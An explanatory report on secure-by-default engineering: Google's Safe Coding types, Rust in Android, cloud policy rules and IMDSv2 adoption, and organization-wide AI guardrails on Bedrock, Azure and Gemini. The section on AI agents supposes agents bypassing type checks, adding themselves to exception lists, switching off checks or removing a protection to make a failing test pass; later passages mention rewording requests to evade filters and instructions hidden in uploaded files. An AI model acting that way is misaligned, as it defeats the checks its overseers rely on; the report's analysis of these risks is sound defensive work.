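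An invariant is a property that a system must keep in every state, whatever its developers or users do. In this example, the invariant is that the command consists only of trusted text, for every query in the application and every possible input. Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, emphasizes the "for all" in such statements. Training and code review cannot guarantee an invariant, because a single forgotten query breaks it. Testing can't either, because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

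The types can guarantee that the new database function receives only trusted text, because it accepts only a TrustedSqlString and every TrustedSqlString is trusted. The permitted functions can only take text that a developer wrote into the program, which is trusted, and join pieces of trusted text. Joining trusted pieces always gives trusted text, however many there are. The argument doesn't depend on what the application is for, so it holds for any application, including those not yet written.

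This greatly reduces the amount of code that people have to check. Suppose a company has 300 applications with 200 queries each. Without the new type, reviewers would have to trace the inputs to 60,000 queries and repeat the work for every release. With it, experts review only the few functions that build queries, plus the exceptions, and review them again only when they change. The compiler checks everything else each time a developer builds an application. Kern's second example is a web framework that checks whether each request has permission before passing it to the application's code. A reviewer needs to read only the framework to confirm that it checks every request.

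The guarantee has gaps. Java's reflection feature lets one part of a program alter another part's private data, which could include the contents of a trusted string. A developer could also write a function that looks up each character of a customer's text in a list of trusted letters and reassembles the text as a TrustedSqlString, and that code would compile. Kern reports that this is not a significant problem at Google, because the trick is so obviously improper that trusted developers are very unlikely to use it. Safe Coding is meant to stop honest mistakes, and Kern does not recommend it against authors who might be malicious.

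Secure-by-default software also enforces only the properties that someone has built into a type. For example, a type that prevents injection won't necessarily stop a query from showing one customer another customer's order.

### What happened at Google

Google has used the same method against cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another person's browser and, for example, read that person's email. Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) reports that ten years earlier, each large web application such as Gmail had tens of these flaws a year. After Google built safe types into the web frameworks its teams share, the number was in the low single digits by 2024 for all applications on those frameworks combined. Kern's 2025 report gives an average of less than one report a year in total for hundreds of applications, though the two figures may cover different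 sets of applications. Part of the remaining risk comes from some older components that are exempt until their teams convert them. For SQL injection, Kern reports no cases in more than a decade across the hundreds of applications that use the safe database functions.

All of this is a before-and-after account by the company that designed the method, and the decline could have other causes. Browsers and testing tools improved over the same decade. The teams that adopted the frameworks early may have been more careful or already had cleaner code. The figures also count reported flaws, so they would fall if researchers stopped looking where they rarely found any.

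These explanations probably account for some of the drop, but they seem unlikely to account for most of it. A single large application once had more of these flaws in a year than hundreds of applications have now. Developers at other companies had the same improved browsers and could buy similar tools, yet cross-site scripting and SQL injection still came second and third in a 2023 ranking of the most persistent software weaknesses. The frameworks also block the mistake directly, because code that contains it doesn't compile. The size of their effect is less certain, and figures for similar Google applications that didn't use them would help to settle it.

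The running costs seem modest, since a small team of security engineers maintains the safe libraries and checks for many thousands of developers. According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, Google's security and framework teams routinely add new protections to existing applications, often without any work by the teams that own them.

### Memory-safe languages

A programming language can also have secure defaults. In C and C++, a faulty program can read or change memory beyond the end of a list, or memory it has already released, and attackers use such errors to take control of the program. Rust, a newer language for similar work, forbids the risky operations by default. A developer who needs one has to put it in a block marked "unsafe", much like a recorded exception.

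Around 2019, the team that builds Android, Google's phone operating system, began to favour memory-safe languages for new code but left most of the existing C and C++ in place. Kern reports that memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, puts the share for 2025 below 20%. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not fall merely because other flaws became more common.

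The total fell sharply even though the old code remained, probably because these flaws are concentrated in code that is new or still changing. If so, a platform team can get much of the benefit of a safe language by making it the default for new projects, without rewriting all its existing code.

Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code has more than a thousand times fewer memory flaws per line than Android's C and C++. The estimate for C and C++ is about 1,000 flaws per million lines. The estimate for Rust rests on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines. One case is little evidence, but even with five more undiscovered flaws, Rust would have 1.2 per million lines, still more than 800 times fewer. A bigger concern is that people have been searching the C and C++ code for much longer.

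The safe language also seems to save work. Android developers spend about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than changes in C++, and they reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, although teams may still have chosen Rust for easier jobs. Keyczar was secure, but so hard to use that people gave up on it. Teams have no such reason to abandon a safe option that also speeds up their work, so k should stay high even without enforcement.

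### Two-step verification and the missing comparison

Google has also changed a default on ordinary users' existing accounts. Two-step verification requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a tap on the owner's phone. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reports that Google turned it on automatically for over 150 million people and made it compulsory for more than 2 million YouTube creators. Kim writes that, as a result, the number of compromised accounts fell by 50% "among those users".

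A stolen password is less useful to a thief who also needs the owner's phone, so the default very likely reduced takeovers. But Kim does not describe a comparison group, and without one the 50% figure could overstate or understate the effect. For example, if takeovers of these accounts fell from 1,000 in the year before the change to 500 in the year after, the default's effect would depend on what happened to similar accounts without it. If takeovers of those accounts fell from 1,000 to 700 over the same period, perhaps because Google had become better at blocking fraudulent emails, the default prevented 200 takeovers out of 700, or 29%. If they rose from 1,000 to 1,500 because attacks were becoming more common, the default prevented 1,000 out of 1,500, or 67%.

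Comparing enrolled accounts with the rest would not isolate the effect of enrolment, because Google may have started with people who were easy to enrol, such as those who already had a phone number on file. Google could have avoided this by enrolling people in random order and comparing those enrolled early with those still waiting. A platform team can test a new content filter the same way, by switching it on for a random half of its applications a few months before the rest.

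Kim also doesn't report how many people turned the second step off again. The 50% measures k and e together if it includes those people, but only e if it leaves them out, and in that case the default prevented less than it seems to have.

### When AI agents write the code

AI agents now write much of the new code, but there is little evidence on how they treat secure defaults. The experiments on students, freelancers and GitHub users took place before these agents were common, and Google's figures do not separate AI-written code from other code.

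Some of these results should carry over to AI agents. A compiler applies the same type check to all code, so an agent that attaches a customer's input to a query will get the same error as a person. The effect of opt-in protections is harder to predict. Today's agents surely know more about hashing than the students in Bonn did, but most of those students failed because they had no reason to think about security, and an agent told only to make registration work might fail for the same reason. Agents have also learned from public code, including the kind of insecure examples that misled PyCrypto's users.

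Researchers could easily test this by giving agents the Bonn task in all four versions, plus a fifth with a secure default. They could then ask for a series of unrelated changes and check whether the protection was still there at the end. The last step matters because an agent may keep a default when it starts a project and remove it weeks later to get a failing test to pass.

Enforced rules raise a different problem, because Safe Coding relies on developers who mean well. Kern can dismiss the function that reassembles a customer's text letter by letter because a trusted developer would be embarrassed to write it. An agent trying every way to make a program compile might write it. If the agent has permission to edit the relevant files, it might also add its own code to the list of exceptions or switch off the check. A platform team can remove that permission, but the second safeguard, review,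 is harder to replace. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* assumes that developers do not deliberately get around the rules when one person writes the code and another reviews it. That assumption is weaker when one agent reviews another's work, particularly if both run on the same model.

Human experts with limited time would still have to approve the exceptions. If agents produce ten times as much code as people do and request exceptions at the same rate per line, the experts will have ten times as many requests to review. They could let the queue grow, which would slow the waiting teams, or review requests less carefully. It would be better to build more safe replacements, so that people and agents need fewer exceptions.

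## How do cloud platforms apply one rule to many teams?

Google could build Safe Coding because it controls the libraries and tools its developers use. Few companies have that much control over their own code, but any company that rents servers, storage or AI models from a cloud provider makes configuration changes through that provider's systems. A policy rule is a machine-readable condition that a cloud platform checks before it allows a configuration or action. The platform team writes the rule once, and the cloud applies it to every team's account. These rules can cover storage, passwords and, more recently, AI filters.

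### What happens to a request for a public bucket

S3, the file storage service in Amazon's cloud, AWS, keeps files in containers called buckets. Anyone on the internet can read a public bucket. Tafani-Dereeper (2025) notes in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that companies have been leaking data, including medical records and database backups, through public cloud storage for over 15 years.

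Suppose a developer at the online retailer creates a bucket for product photographs and wants to make it public so that an outside design agency can see them. The bucket also contains a spreadsheet of customers' addresses, which the developer has forgotten about. The retailer has a separate AWS account for each application, and the platform team manages all the accounts together as one "organization". The request to open the bucket meets several checks:

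1. **The developer's permissions.** AWS looks up what the developer's role may do. If the role can't change who has access to a bucket, the request fails here.
2. **The organization's limits on permissions.** A service control policy sets the most that anyone in an account may do. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, such a policy never grants a permission. AWS allows an action only if the role's own permissions allow it and so does every level of the organization above the account. This binds even an account administrator whose role allows everything.
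3. **The organization's rule on public access.** The platform team has attached a policy to the whole organization that blocks public access to S3. AWS rejects any request that violates this block, whether the organization, the account or the bucket itself set it.
4. **The decision.** The developer gets an error message, and the bucket stays private.
5. **The record.** The platform team can use CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, to see where the policy is attached and whether it is in force in each account.

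AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025) announced the third check in November 2025. Until then, a platform team had to turn on the block in each account and then add a service control policy that stopped people from turning it off. Now new accounts inherit the block. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 policies*, each account returns to its previous settings if the platform team removes the organization-level policy, so the team can undo a mistake quickly.

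Service control policies have two gaps. They restrict only the organization's own users and programs, so they don't stop a stranger from reading a bucket that is already public. They also don't apply to the management account, from which a company administers all its other accounts. AWS advises customers to keep ordinary work out of that account, but Datadog found in 2026 that 14% of organizations run servers in it, up from 9% a year earlier.

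### How the three largest clouds differ

AWS service control policies limit what people and programs may do. Azure Policy and Google Cloud's organization policies mostly limit how resources such as servers and storage buckets may be set up. Google Cloud describes this as the difference between "who" and "what".

| | AWS service control policies | Azure Policy | Google Cloud organization policies |
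|---|---|---|---|
| Audit-only mode | No | Yes | Yes, for some rules |
| Denial | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic correction | No | Yes | No, people fix violations by hand |
| Exceptions | Put the account in a group without the rule, or write a condition into the rule | Recorded exemption, with an optional end date | Tag the resource, or set a different rule lower in the hierarchy |
| Existing resources | Limits what people can do to them from now on | Reports violations and can correct them | Usually leaves them as they are |

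In audit-only mode, the cloud platform checks each request against the rule and logs violations but does not block them. Google Cloud's *Test organization policies* gives a sample log entry for a request that went through. The entry records the live result as "ALLOWED" and the result under the trial rule as "DENIED". A platform team can search for that combination to find every request the new rule would have blocked.

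Azure can automatically correct a request that breaks a rule. Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics* explains that Azure applies rules that modify a request before rules that deny one. If a team asks for public storage and one rule changes the setting to private, a second rule against public storage doesn't block the request, so the team gets working storage instead of an error. This is less disruptive, but the developer may not notice the change and may spend hours working out why the public can't open the files.

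Rules can also combine badly. In Microsoft's example, one rule allows a department to create resources only in the western United States, and another allows a group inside that department to create them only in the east. If both rules deny violations, the group can't create any resources. Azure always applies the most restrictive combination, which is safe, but somebody has to keep track of how the rules interact.

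The clouds also handle exceptions differently. An Azure exemption applies to a particular resource or group of resources and can have an optional expiry date. Microsoft's compliance reports list exempt resources separately. This is close to the recorded exception described earlier. With Google's tags, a rule can apply only to resources tagged "development", for example. This is convenient for large groups of resources, but anyone with permission to change a tag can also change whether the rule applies.

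### Moving a rule from audit-only to enforced

A rule that reaches every team can also break every team's systems at once. Microsoft's *Safe deployment of Azure Policy assignments* therefore recommends introducing rules gradually. It divides a company's systems into tiers, in its example by region, from the least critical to the most critical. For a rule against public storage, the process works like this:

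1. The platform team assigns the rule to the least critical tier in audit-only mode.
2. After the first scan, it compares the violations with what it expected and checks that applications still work. An unexpected result stops the rollout until somebody explains it.
3. It extends the audit one tier at a time until the rule covers everything.
4. It changes the rule from "audit" to "deny" in a single region and tests that Azure really does refuse a forbidden request.
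5. It extends denial to the other regions, with the same checks at each step.

The guide is confusing about where denial should begin. In the text, it begins with tier 0, the guide's label for the most critical systems, but in the sample code it begins in the region where the audit started. Starting with the least critical region fits the purpose better.

Teams do most of the work between the audit and the first denial. Suppose the retailer's audit finds 40 public storage containers. Nobody needs 30 of them, so their owners close them. Eight hold images for the shop's website, which the teams move to a content delivery network, a service that hands out copies of files so the storage can stay private. The last two belong to a partner's old system that can't change before spring, so they get exemptions that expire in April. When denial begins, it doesn't break anything the audit found.

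An audit can still miss infrequent access. If the retailer's accounts team opens a container to its auditors for one week every January, an audit in October will not find it. Rules that apply only to new resources avoid some of this risk. Google Cloud says its new rules usually leave existing resources alone so that a rule can't shut down a customer's business. However, the company says its rule against public storage covers both old and new buckets. A long audit is more important for a rule like that.

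AWS service control policies are harder to test before they take effect. LocalStack, a company that sells tools for testing AWS software, points out that these policies have no audit-only mode and that AWS's simulator can't test any policy that contains conditions. AWS recommends creating a separate group, attaching the policy to it and moving accounts in a few at a time. It also suggests checking which services each account has used recently. Moving accounts gradually limits how many teams a bad rule can affect, but the first teams moved still discover a problem only when the rule blocks something they need.

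### The slow spread of a safer metadata service

The best-documented case of a cloud default changing over several years concerns credentials on AWS instances, the virtual servers that customers rent. Programs on an instance often need access to other services, so they can request temporary credentials from a metadata service at a fixed internal address.

In version 1 of this service, a program only has to send a simple request to get an answer, which is a problem if the program fetches web addresses for its users. For example, the retailer's site might let customers import a picture by pasting a link. If an attacker pastes the metadata service's address instead, the application fetches it and returns the server's credentials to the attacker. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) reports that attackers used this technique in several well-known breaches, including one at the bank Capital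 One. Version 2, known as IMDSv2, requires a program to obtain a token first and present it with each request. An attacker who can only make the application fetch a link usually can't do that.

AWS released version 2 of its Instance Metadata Service (IMDSv2) in November 2019, but the protection is incomplete unless the customer also turns off version 1. An instance "enforces" IMDSv2 when only version 2 works. The table combines Datadog's yearly counts with dates from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) and other announcements.

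| Year | Instances enforcing IMDSv2 | Changes since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7% | None. Customers had to turn off version 1 themselves |
| 2023 | 21% | October 2022: makers of machine images can require version 2. March 2023: Amazon's own new Linux image does so |
| 2024 | 32% | November 2023: quick launches from AWS's website require it. March 2024: customers can make it their account's default. Mid-2024: planned date for new server types to require it |
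| 2025 | About half | None in AWS's timeline, which ends in mid-2024 |

A machine image is the template an instance starts from. The date of the image option comes from the Fedora Project's *Register EC2 Cloud Images with IMDSv2-only AMI flag*, the 2023 figure comes from Datadog's *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024), and the 2025 figure comes from Tafani-Dereeper.

After almost three years, a free and safer option had reached only 7% of instances. This fits the evidence that opt-in protection achieves little when nobody asks for it. At the time, Datadog attributed the low adoption to the lack of a secure default. The share then rose as AWS changed one default after another.

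Comparing new and old instances gives better evidence of a change in how instances are launched. In September 2024, Datadog found that 42% of running instances launched in the previous two weeks enforced IMDSv2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. A general campaign to fix instances would have raised both figures. Changes that apply only at launch would produce roughly this gap, but customers could also have produced it by updating their own launch scripts and leaving their old instances alone.

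Defaults probably don't explain the whole rise. Datadog also credits wider awareness of the problem, and the March 2024 change only let customers switch the default on themselves, separately in each region (AWS, 2024). In addition, 22% of companies enforced IMDSv2 on none of their instances and 23% enforced it on all of them. A company with three servers can easily have a rate of zero or 100%, but the split suggests that many companies made a deliberate decision. Some of the increase may also come from differences in the customers sampled, since the samples grew from about 600 organizations in 2022 to thousands in 2024.

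In 2024, more than half of new instances still did not enforce version 2. AWS had changed the default only for some ways of launching an instance, so a script that used an older image could still create a server that allowed both versions. A year later, Tafani-Dereeper wrote that new instances "often" still allowed both.

A default for new resources also spreads only as fast as customers replace old ones. If a company replaces 5% of its instances each month, chosen at random, a default that applies to every new instance will cover 46% of them after one year and 71% after two. In practice the choice isn't random, because the servers that last longest are often ones that nobody wants to change. An old server with version 1 turned on doesn't become safer with age, whereas Android could leave its old code alone because memory flaws were concentrated in new code.

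Datadog found that 70% of instances had used only version 2 in the previous two weeks, although only 32% enforced it. So at least 38% left version 1 open without using it in that time, and their owners could probably have closed it without affecting their applications. However, a two-week window could miss a program that runs once a month.

For the rest, someone has to find and change the programs that still use version 1. *From Detection to Enforcement* divides this work into discovery, attribution, migration and enforcement. AWS can count version 1 requests from each instance, which covers much of the discovery. Attribution means finding the team that owns each program, and can be the slowest step if nobody has labelled the servers. Engineers may have to trace a program back through the release pipeline to its source code and see who last changed it. The owners then migrate by updating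 their libraries and settings, and the platform team enforces version 2 after they finish.

AWS offers both an opt-out default and an enforced rule for this last step. According to AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances*, an account default starts new instances with version 1 off, but a developer can turn it back on. Under enforcement, an instance that would allow version 1 fails to launch. Neither option changes existing instances that have version 1 on, but enforcement stops anyone from turning version 1 back on where it is already off.

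### New buckets and old buckets

Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to new S3 buckets by default, while older buckets keep their existing settings. Datadog found that the share of buckets with public access fully blocked, at either the bucket or account level, rose from 73% in 2023 to 79% in 2024. Tafani-Dereeper describes adoption as levelling off in 2025.

The share of buckets that were public barely changed, from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48% in 2024. A fully blocked bucket can't be public, so all the public ones were among the 27% without a full block in 2023 and the 21% without one in 2024. About 5.6% of those buckets were public in 2023 and about 7% in 2024. The block seems to have spread mainly to buckets that would have been private anyway.

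The default may still have prevented accidents in new buckets that would otherwise have raised the public share. Some buckets are also public on purpose. Datadog left out those that customers had set up as websites, but people share files openly in other ways too. Still, coverage rose six points while exposure barely fell, which is what the simple model predicts when most of the risk comes from resources the control doesn't cover.

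Microsoft began to block public access by default on new Azure storage accounts in November 2023. The share of public containers fell from 5% to 2.6% in about a year, even though only 42% of containers were in accounts with the block. Datadog calls secure defaults "extremely powerful" based on such figures. But if the default left old accounts unchanged, it couldn't have halved the public share unless customers created many new containers or deleted many old ones. Some customers probably made old containers private themselves.

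Google Cloud also started with new customers. It enforces baseline rules, including a ban on one kind of long-lived key, for every organization created since 3 May 2024, but it left existing organizations as they were. All three companies avoided breaking their customers' systems, but they left customers to find the older, probably riskier settings themselves.

### Unsafe defaults and unused powers

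Unsafe defaults also persist. For example, 97% of Azure organizations leave long-lived keys in place on their AI resources (which Azure calls Foundry resources). Criminals steal such keys and resell access to the models, so keeping an unused key adds risk without any benefit.

Datadog's November 2026 study also has figures for the other two clouds. Nearly half of the organizations that use Google's Gemini models use long-lived Gemini keys, but only 17% of those that use Bedrock, Amazon's model service, use Bedrock keys. These figures count organizations that use the keys, while the Azure figure counts organizations where the keys exist and would work. The gap of 80 percentage points between Azure and Bedrock therefore doesn't measure the effect of Azure's default. A fairer comparison would need the share of Azure organizations whose programs log in with the keys, which Datadog doesn't give.

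Even so, the default leaves many keys in place that their owners never asked for. Microsoft could create new resources without keys and let customers request them. A customer's platform team could already write a policy rule against the keys, but the 97% figure suggests few have.

Companies also leave some of AWS's central controls unused. Datadog found that 96% of organizations use AWS Organizations, the tool that groups accounts and makes service control policies possible. One valuable use of these policies is a data perimeter, which lets credentials work only from trusted accounts or networks, so stolen credentials don't work elsewhere. Only 2.3% of organizations build data perimeters with service control policies, up from 0.7% in 2025.

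The 2.3% includes only organizations whose service control policies have conditions typical of a data perimeter, so the other 97.7% may still have service control policies of other kinds. A company that uses a policy only to ban version 1 of the metadata service, for example, would not count. Datadog also excluded organizations that have none of the storage, network or policy features it examined, so the base for the 2.3% isn't exactly the same as that for the 96%.

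Most companies that want data perimeters build them piece by piece. 55% of organizations have one in some form, and 47% write the rules into individual buckets. A company with 500 buckets has to write 500 correct policies and add another for each new bucket. A central rule would cover them all, but switching it on is risky because there is no audit-only mode to show what it would block. The CNCF survey found that many companies also have no single team in charge of the platform, so there may be nobody with both the authority to set the rule and the time to deal with whatever it breaks.

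### Microsoft's build pipelines

Microsoft has tried to use central control more fully internally. It launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, a few months after it disclosed that hackers had read government email hosted on its cloud. In the programme's September 2024 progress report, Microsoft said that 85% of the production build pipelines for its commercial cloud used centrally governed templates.

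A platform team keeps control of a centrally governed template, unlike a starter project that each team copies, so it can add a security check once and have it run in every pipeline that uses the template. With 85% template coverage, Microsoft can apply a new check to most releases quickly.

The 85% figure measures coverage, which corresponds to k in the simple model, or to r and k together. It does not show whether incidents fell, because it does not measure e, the share of harm that the template's checks prevent. The remaining 15% could matter more than its size suggests if it includes the oldest or most unusual systems, as the public buckets did on AWS. Once managers treat such a percentage as a target, teams may move to the template without becoming any safer. Microsoft could measure the template's effect by comparing the number of flawed or tampered releases from similar pipelines with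 and without it.

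## Which guardrails can an AI platform apply to every application?

A policy rule can keep all of a company's storage private, and since April 2026 AWS customers have been able to apply AI filters in much the same way. Customers of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, can combine several filters into guardrails, which can block hateful or violent content, refuse topics the customer lists, redact personal details and detect answers that don't match their source material.

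AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a way to require a particular guardrail through the permissions of people and programs, but platform teams still had to configure guardrails account by account. On April 3, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) announced a release that lets platform teams apply one guardrail to every account in the organization.

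### How Bedrock applies one guardrail to every account

Suppose the online retailer's platform team wants to block hateful and violent content in all its applications. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples*, the process works like this:

1. The platform team creates a guardrail in the company's management account and saves a numbered version of it. Nobody can edit a numbered version, and AWS doesn't accept a draft.
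2. It attaches a permission to the guardrail that lets the company's other accounts use it.
3. It writes a Bedrock policy that names the guardrail, the version and the region where it applies. The policy can also include or exclude particular models.
4. It attaches the policy to the whole organization, a group of accounts or a single account. Every account below that point inherits it.
5. Bedrock then checks each prompt and each answer against the guardrail, whether or not the application's developers asked for it.

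Accounts and applications can add their own guardrails to the organization's. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a guide from the feature's preview period, explains that Bedrock runs all three and applies the strictest setting where they overlap. For example, the retailer's customer service account might add a ban on legal advice, and the order assistant might redact card numbers. If a customer asks whether a late delivery is grounds for a lawsuit, the account's guardrail blocks the question even though the other two would let it through.

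Product teams can therefore add restrictions but can't remove the platform's. A team that needs a looser filter has to persuade the platform team to attach a different policy to its account or to exclude the model it uses from the current one.

In Bedrock, developers can tag the parts of a prompt that they want a guardrail to check. By default, Bedrock ignores the tags and checks everything, but if the platform team chooses "selective" checking, a developer could tag one harmless word and leave the rest unchecked. Under that setting, Bedrock also skips any system prompt that has no tags.

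AWS's sample policy uses selective checking for system prompts. This can save money, because AWS charges by the amount of text and system prompts make up most of what teams send to models. But it is safe only if the system prompt contains only the team's own words. If the order assistant pastes a customer's delivery note into the system prompt, the guardrail doesn't check the note.

### Set-up mistakes that block model calls

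Every program that calls a model needs permission to use the enforced guardrail. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* warns that calls made without this permission will fail with an "AccessDenied" error. For example, if the order assistant runs under a role that can only call one model, which is normally good security practice, it will stop working when the platform team attaches the policy, even though its developers have changed nothing. AWS strongly recommends testing the permission from every role beforehand.

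If a typing error leaves a malformed guardrail identifier in the policy, all Bedrock calls fail in every account the policy covers.

Some models don't support guardrails, including embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. In the preview, calling one under an enforced guardrail produced an error, so an organization-wide filter could have broken the retailer's product search. The general release lets organizations exclude models, and AWS's sample policy excludes two embedding models, presumably for this reason. A platform team has to keep the list of excluded models short, because the organization-wide filter doesn't apply to any chat model on it.

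An AWS guardrail exists in only one region, so a company that uses models in Virginia and Frankfurt needs two guardrails and has to name both in its policy. If it forgets Frankfurt, calls there still succeed, so the mistake can go unnoticed, but they are unfiltered unless the account or application has its own guardrail. The platform team could prevent this with a service control policy that blocks Bedrock in any region without a guardrail.

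Product teams also bear some of the running costs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* notes that AWS charges for each enforced guardrail and counts the checks towards the usage limits of the account that makes the call, so a busy application could reach a limit that it never came near before. AWS advises customers to start with a few accounts, and Microsoft recommends the same gradual approach for policy rules.

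Even a perfect set-up covers only calls to Bedrock. An application that calls another provider directly bypasses the guardrail.

### What Microsoft and Google switch on

A Bedrock guardrail does nothing until a customer creates one. Microsoft and Google apply some protection to every customer, but they have chosen very different defaults for the rest:

| | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI text models | Google's Gemini models |
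|---|---|---|
| Always on | No filter is entirely fixed, but only approved customers can switch off the four core filters | Child sexual abuse material, sensitive personal data, and severe harms such as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons |
| On, but adjustable | Core filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, plus checks for jailbreaks and for copied text or code | None |
| Off until the customer turns them on | Checks for malicious instructions hidden in documents, for personal data and for claims that the source material doesn't support | Filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks |

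Microsoft sets its four core filters to "medium" for both prompts and answers. A customer can choose another level but has to apply to Microsoft to turn a filter off, so the arrangement is close to a default with a recorded exception.

According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. That includes Gemini 4 Argon, which Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists as supporting the filters. Google's *Safety and content filters* gives the same default for Google Cloud customers, but one of its code samples still labels "medium" as the default, so a developer who read only the sample would think the filters were on.

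Google leaves Gemini's safety filters off by default, citing the "inherent safety" of its models, which it trains to avoid harmful answers. This is reasonable if the filters would mostly block what the models already refuse. But Google also describes the filters as independent of the model, so they should catch some harmful answers that training doesn't prevent. Many Gemini applications probably run without the filters, since people often keep defaults.

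Gemini and Azure applications also run on different models, so the difference in defaults alone doesn't show that Gemini applications do more harm. To test the default fairly, researchers could send the same harmful requests to the same Gemini model with the filters off and then on, and count the harmful answers each time.

Microsoft's settings are also easy to misread. The "low" setting blocks the most, because it blocks content of low severity and above, while "high" blocks only the most severe content. Yet Microsoft labels "low" as the least restrictive setting and "high" as the most restrictive, so a careful developer who followed the labels would choose "high", the weakest filter.

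### When central and local settings conflict

A central guardrail is only an enforced rule if product teams can't replace it. The platforms differ on this, and on what happens when a filter doesn't work:

| | If settings conflict | If something breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | The strictest setting applies | Mistakes in the set-up block model calls |
| Microsoft Foundry | An agent's guardrail replaces its model's, and a single request can name a different guardrail | If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered |
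| Google Model Armor | A project's settings replace the organization's, and a request can replace the project's | If the service is unreachable or has an error, the request goes through unscreened |

In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, a guardrail set on an agent overrides the one on its model. If a product team gives its agent a loose guardrail, such as one that doesn't check tool calls, that guardrail applies even if the platform team put a more careful one on the model. Developers can also override the model's guardrail for a single request by naming a different one in the request's header.

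A platform team can set minimum controls for a whole Azure subscription, with exceptions for particular models or groups of resources. Microsoft then scans the deployed models, lists those that fall short and offers a "Fix now" button. This works more like an audit than a block, because somebody has to notice the violation and press the button. The scan compares each model's settings with the minimum controls, so it probably misses a guardrail that is set only in a request.

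Model Armor is a Google service that screens prompts and answers. Google's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that companies have to switch it on for Gemini calls in each project. Once on, it inspects content but doesn't block it by default, and it can't screen uploaded files such as PDFs. The retailer's assistant could therefore receive a harmful instruction in a customer's scanned receipt without Model Armor checking it.

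Google's *Configure floor settings* calls the minimum protection a "floor", but a project can replace or disable the floor it inherits. Changing these settings requires a particular administrator role, so a platform team can keep control by withholding that role from product teams. Google also rejects new templates that are weaker than the floor, which limits what a developer can do with a single request.

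Microsoft and Google let requests through when a filter fails because blocking them would cause an outage. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that the response then contains an error message, so an application can check for it and withhold the answer. Developers have to write that check themselves, and without it a company could have a filter on every model and not know that some answers went unfiltered.

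### Why a filter is not an invariant

The type check in Safe Coding gives a definite result, but a content filter has to classify text by its meaning. The filter is usually another AI model, which rates how likely the text is to be harmful, how severe the harm would be, or both. The platform then blocks anything rated at or above the customer's threshold.

No threshold can perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because people with good and bad intentions can use the same words. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant how much of its rat poison would kill a dog. The customer may have found a chewed packet on the kitchen floor, or may be planning to poison a neighbour's pet. A lower threshold blocks more poisoners but also more worried owners.

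Google's Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching someone might get a higher probability rating than one about a robot slashing someone, though many people would consider the slashing worse. People can also get around a filter by rewording a harmful request until the filter no longer detects it.

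An invariant in code holds until somebody changes the code, but a filter's performance can change when the model or the users change, even if every setting stays the same. Google ties each version of its adjustable filters to a version of the model, so a team that upgrades its model may also get a different filter. AWS offers "automated reasoning" checks, which use formal logic to test answers against written rules, but it doesn't support them in organization-wide guardrails.

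### How often is a block correct?

AWS advertises that Bedrock's guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content. This is the company's own best-case figure, and its announcement includes no figure for how much harmless content the guardrails block by mistake. The rate of mistaken blocks is important because nearly all requests to an ordinary application are harmless.

Suppose the retailer's applications receive 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 0.1% are harmful, and the filter blocks 88% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. The 88% comes from AWS, and the other figures are assumptions.

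- Of the 1,000 harmful requests, the filter blocks 880 and misses 120.
- Of the 999,000 harmless requests, it blocks 9,990.
- It blocks 10,870 requests in total, so only 880 out of 10,870 blocks, or about 8%, are correct.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Harmful share of requests | Harmless requests blocked | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
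| 0.1% | 1% | 880 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 880 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 1% | 8,800 | 9,900 | 47% |
| 10% | 1% | 88,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The same filter could therefore be right 8% of the time in a shop's assistant and 91% of the time on a public chatbot that attracts a lot of abuse. A platform team that tested it only on the chatbot would greatly overestimate how often it is right in the shop's assistant.

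A filter can be worth having even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless. In the first case, it blocks about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one. That is worthwhile if the mistaken blocks only make customers rephrase a question and the harmful requests could lead to somebody's death, but probably not if the harmful requests are mostly insults.

The trade-off looks worse after accounting for the model's own refusals. If the model would have refused 90% of the harmful requests anyway, and the filter catches the remaining 10% at the same rate as the rest, the filter prevents only 88 harmful answers, and the retailer blocks about 114 harmless requests for each one. This is the strongest case for Google's default, though it depends on how much the model refuses and on whether the filter catches different requests from those the model refuses.

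Each added guardrail can block more harmless requests. If the organization's, the account's and the application's guardrails each block 1% of harmless requests, together they block between 1% and 3%, depending on how often they block the same ones. Microsoft estimates that each check also adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that checks the user's message, ten tool calls, the ten results and the final answer makes 22 checks, which would add 1.1 to 2.2 seconds if they ran one after another.

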